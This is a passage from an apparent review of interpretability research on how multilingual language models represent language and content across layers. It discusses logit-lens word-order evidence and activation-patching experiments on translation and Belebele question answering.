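The study also used sets of sentences in which languages differ in the position of the main verb or of a verb like "has to". The peaks came in the same order in eight of the nine combinations of model and set. Two of those eight, both with mGPT, are weak evidence, because the rise for word order alone rounds to .00, and the layer of a peak that small is meaningless. Even in the larger models, "verte" rarely became the likely answer. The sentences were also short and artificial. mGPT and Aya showed the same tendency on sentences from FLORES, but there were only 27 of them.

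The logit lens shows that when Llama translated the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". French puts the noun first ("pomme rouge"), so the middle layers were already following French word order while their nearest output vectors were English. If Llama had composed an English sentence and then translated it, the middle layers would have favoured "red".

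This suggests a role for word matches that tests on single words could not reveal. Choosing between "car" and "green" means choosing which source word to translate next. If the model makes this choice before it retrieves the word's content, attention heads like those that link source words to output words could then retrieve that content. The study did not test whether they do.

### Matched and shuffled sentences

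Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used real sentences instead of constructed phrases. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer and only for the first step of generation.

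An improvement from copying a state could come from the meaning of the sentence or from something more general, such as a signal to write English. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor. The matched donor came from the same sentence and the shuffled donor from a different one. The third was the average state over all successful runs. The fourth was the average difference between successful and failing runs, added to the recipient's own state.

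In Gemma 3 4B, all four donors had nearly the same effect at layer 16. When the successful run was into English and the failing one was into another language, each donor made the model switch to English, whether or not it came from the right sentence. The matched donor began to outperform the others only at layer 17. To isolate the effect of content, Qian and Scherrer looked at pairs with the same target language, where the model could not switch languages. In these pairs, the matched donor raised chrF by 1.79 points and the shuffled one lowered it by 2.35. Switches to languages other than English mostly began around layer 24.

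| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

Dumas and colleagues found that the language comes before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that the final language comes after the content. The choice of languages may explain part of the conflict. The first experiment used Italian, which is written in the Latin script and has plenty of training text, and Qian and Scherrer found that switches into such languages also came early. The scoring also differed, because Dumas and colleagues looked at the first token of the answer, while Qian and Scherrer let the model write a whole sentence under a prompt that still named the original language. A model could begin in the donor's language and then return to the one in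 the prompt, which is especially likely with similar languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, where the first word may be the same.

Qian and Scherrer also applied the method to Belebele, using questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With the shuffled donor it levelled off at 26 per cent, about the rate for guessing among four options. Copying one state corrected many answers but barely improved a translation. This fits the claim about word matches, since a translation needs one source word after another and a single state at the end of the prompt cannot supply them all. It also fits an explanation based on length, because the Belebele answer is a single letter and Qian and Scherrer changed only the first step of writing.

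The comparison between matched and shuffled donors has another weakness on Belebele. By layer 17, the state may already contain the answer letter the model is about to write. A matched donor always has the right letter, and a shuffled donor has it about one time in four. Even if the state held only the letter, matched donors would succeed and shuffled donors would perform at chance, which is what happened.

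### English states in Italian questions

Ravisankar and colleagues dealt with this problem when they copied states between languages, which they did in addition to correlating alignment with accuracy. They took the 148 Belebele questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and wrongly in Italian. Each prompt gave the passage, the question and lettered options, and the model had to choose a letter. The letters were the same in both languages, so the ends of the two prompts matched token by token, and a state from the end of the English prompt could be copied to the matching token in the Italian one.

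They copied English states into the Italian run one layer at a time and counted an answer as corrected if the right letter now had the highest score. Copying the state of the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 102 of the 148 answers (68.9 per cent).

The control used the state of an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. For example, if the right answer to the Italian question about insects' wings is B, the control state might come from an English question about a railway whose answer is also B. If the matching state, taken from the same question in English, carried only "the answer is B", the control should have worked just as well. But 61 of the 148 answers (41.2 per cent) became correct only with the matching state. The other 41 corrections also occurred with the control, so the letter, or some general effect of inserting an English state, is enough to explain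 them.

The effect depended heavily on the token and layer at which the state was copied. Copying at the last token corrected few answers up to layer 15, then more and more, reaching nearly 100 per cent at the final layer. That last figure is trivial, because the last token's final state determines the answer, so copying it copies the English answer. At the second-to-last token, corrections jumped at layer 14 and fell in the later layers, by which point the answer in the Italian run was already determined. Ravisankar and colleagues found that matched states also worked better than the control in a few middle layers for other languages.

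This is the best causal evidence that understanding can benefit from a shared representation of a whole text. The copied state sits at the end of the prompt and can draw on everything before it, so it is closer to a sentence vector than to the state of a word. But the control only rules out the possibility that the copy carries the letter of the answer. Ravisankar and colleagues note that a model may also store the answer's text. For the question about wings, the English run may have reached the answer "hiding places" by layer 14, and the copy would then give the Italian run that answer rather than a better understanding of the passage. Many Belebele passages come with more than one question, so a researcher could check this by copying the English state from a different question about the same passage. If that also corrected the answer more often than copying from an unrelated question did,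 the benefit would have to come from the passage.

A state that repairs an answer also need not be one that the model normally uses, so the repair does not show why the model failed. Llama may reach its correct Italian answers through states quite unlike the English ones, and the 148 questions would not reveal this because the model got all of them wrong in Italian. Copying Italian states into the English run would test whether poorly aligned states cause the failures. If they do, they should make the English run fail more often than Italian states from questions that the model answered correctly in Italian.

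None of these experiments changed the state of one word inside a real passage and measured the effect on both translation and understanding. A researcher could take a French passage about a train that is "en retard" (late), replace the state of "retard" with the English state for "early", and have the model translate the passage and answer a question about it. If the translation contained "early" but the answer still depended on the train being late, the model would be using different information for the two tasks. If both changed, it would be using the same word state for both, as Dumas and colleagues found for translation and definition.

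Most of these results come from models with between one and nine billion parameters, and the few checks on larger ones cover only single words. In the most informative of these checks, a comparison by Bafna and colleagues on four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B solved about as many words internally as the 8B version but got more of them right at the output, although many of its failures still came at that stage. Greater size seems to have improved the model's ability to produce words more than its ability to understand them, so the gap between these abilities may be smaller in the largest current models than in those researchers have examined internally.
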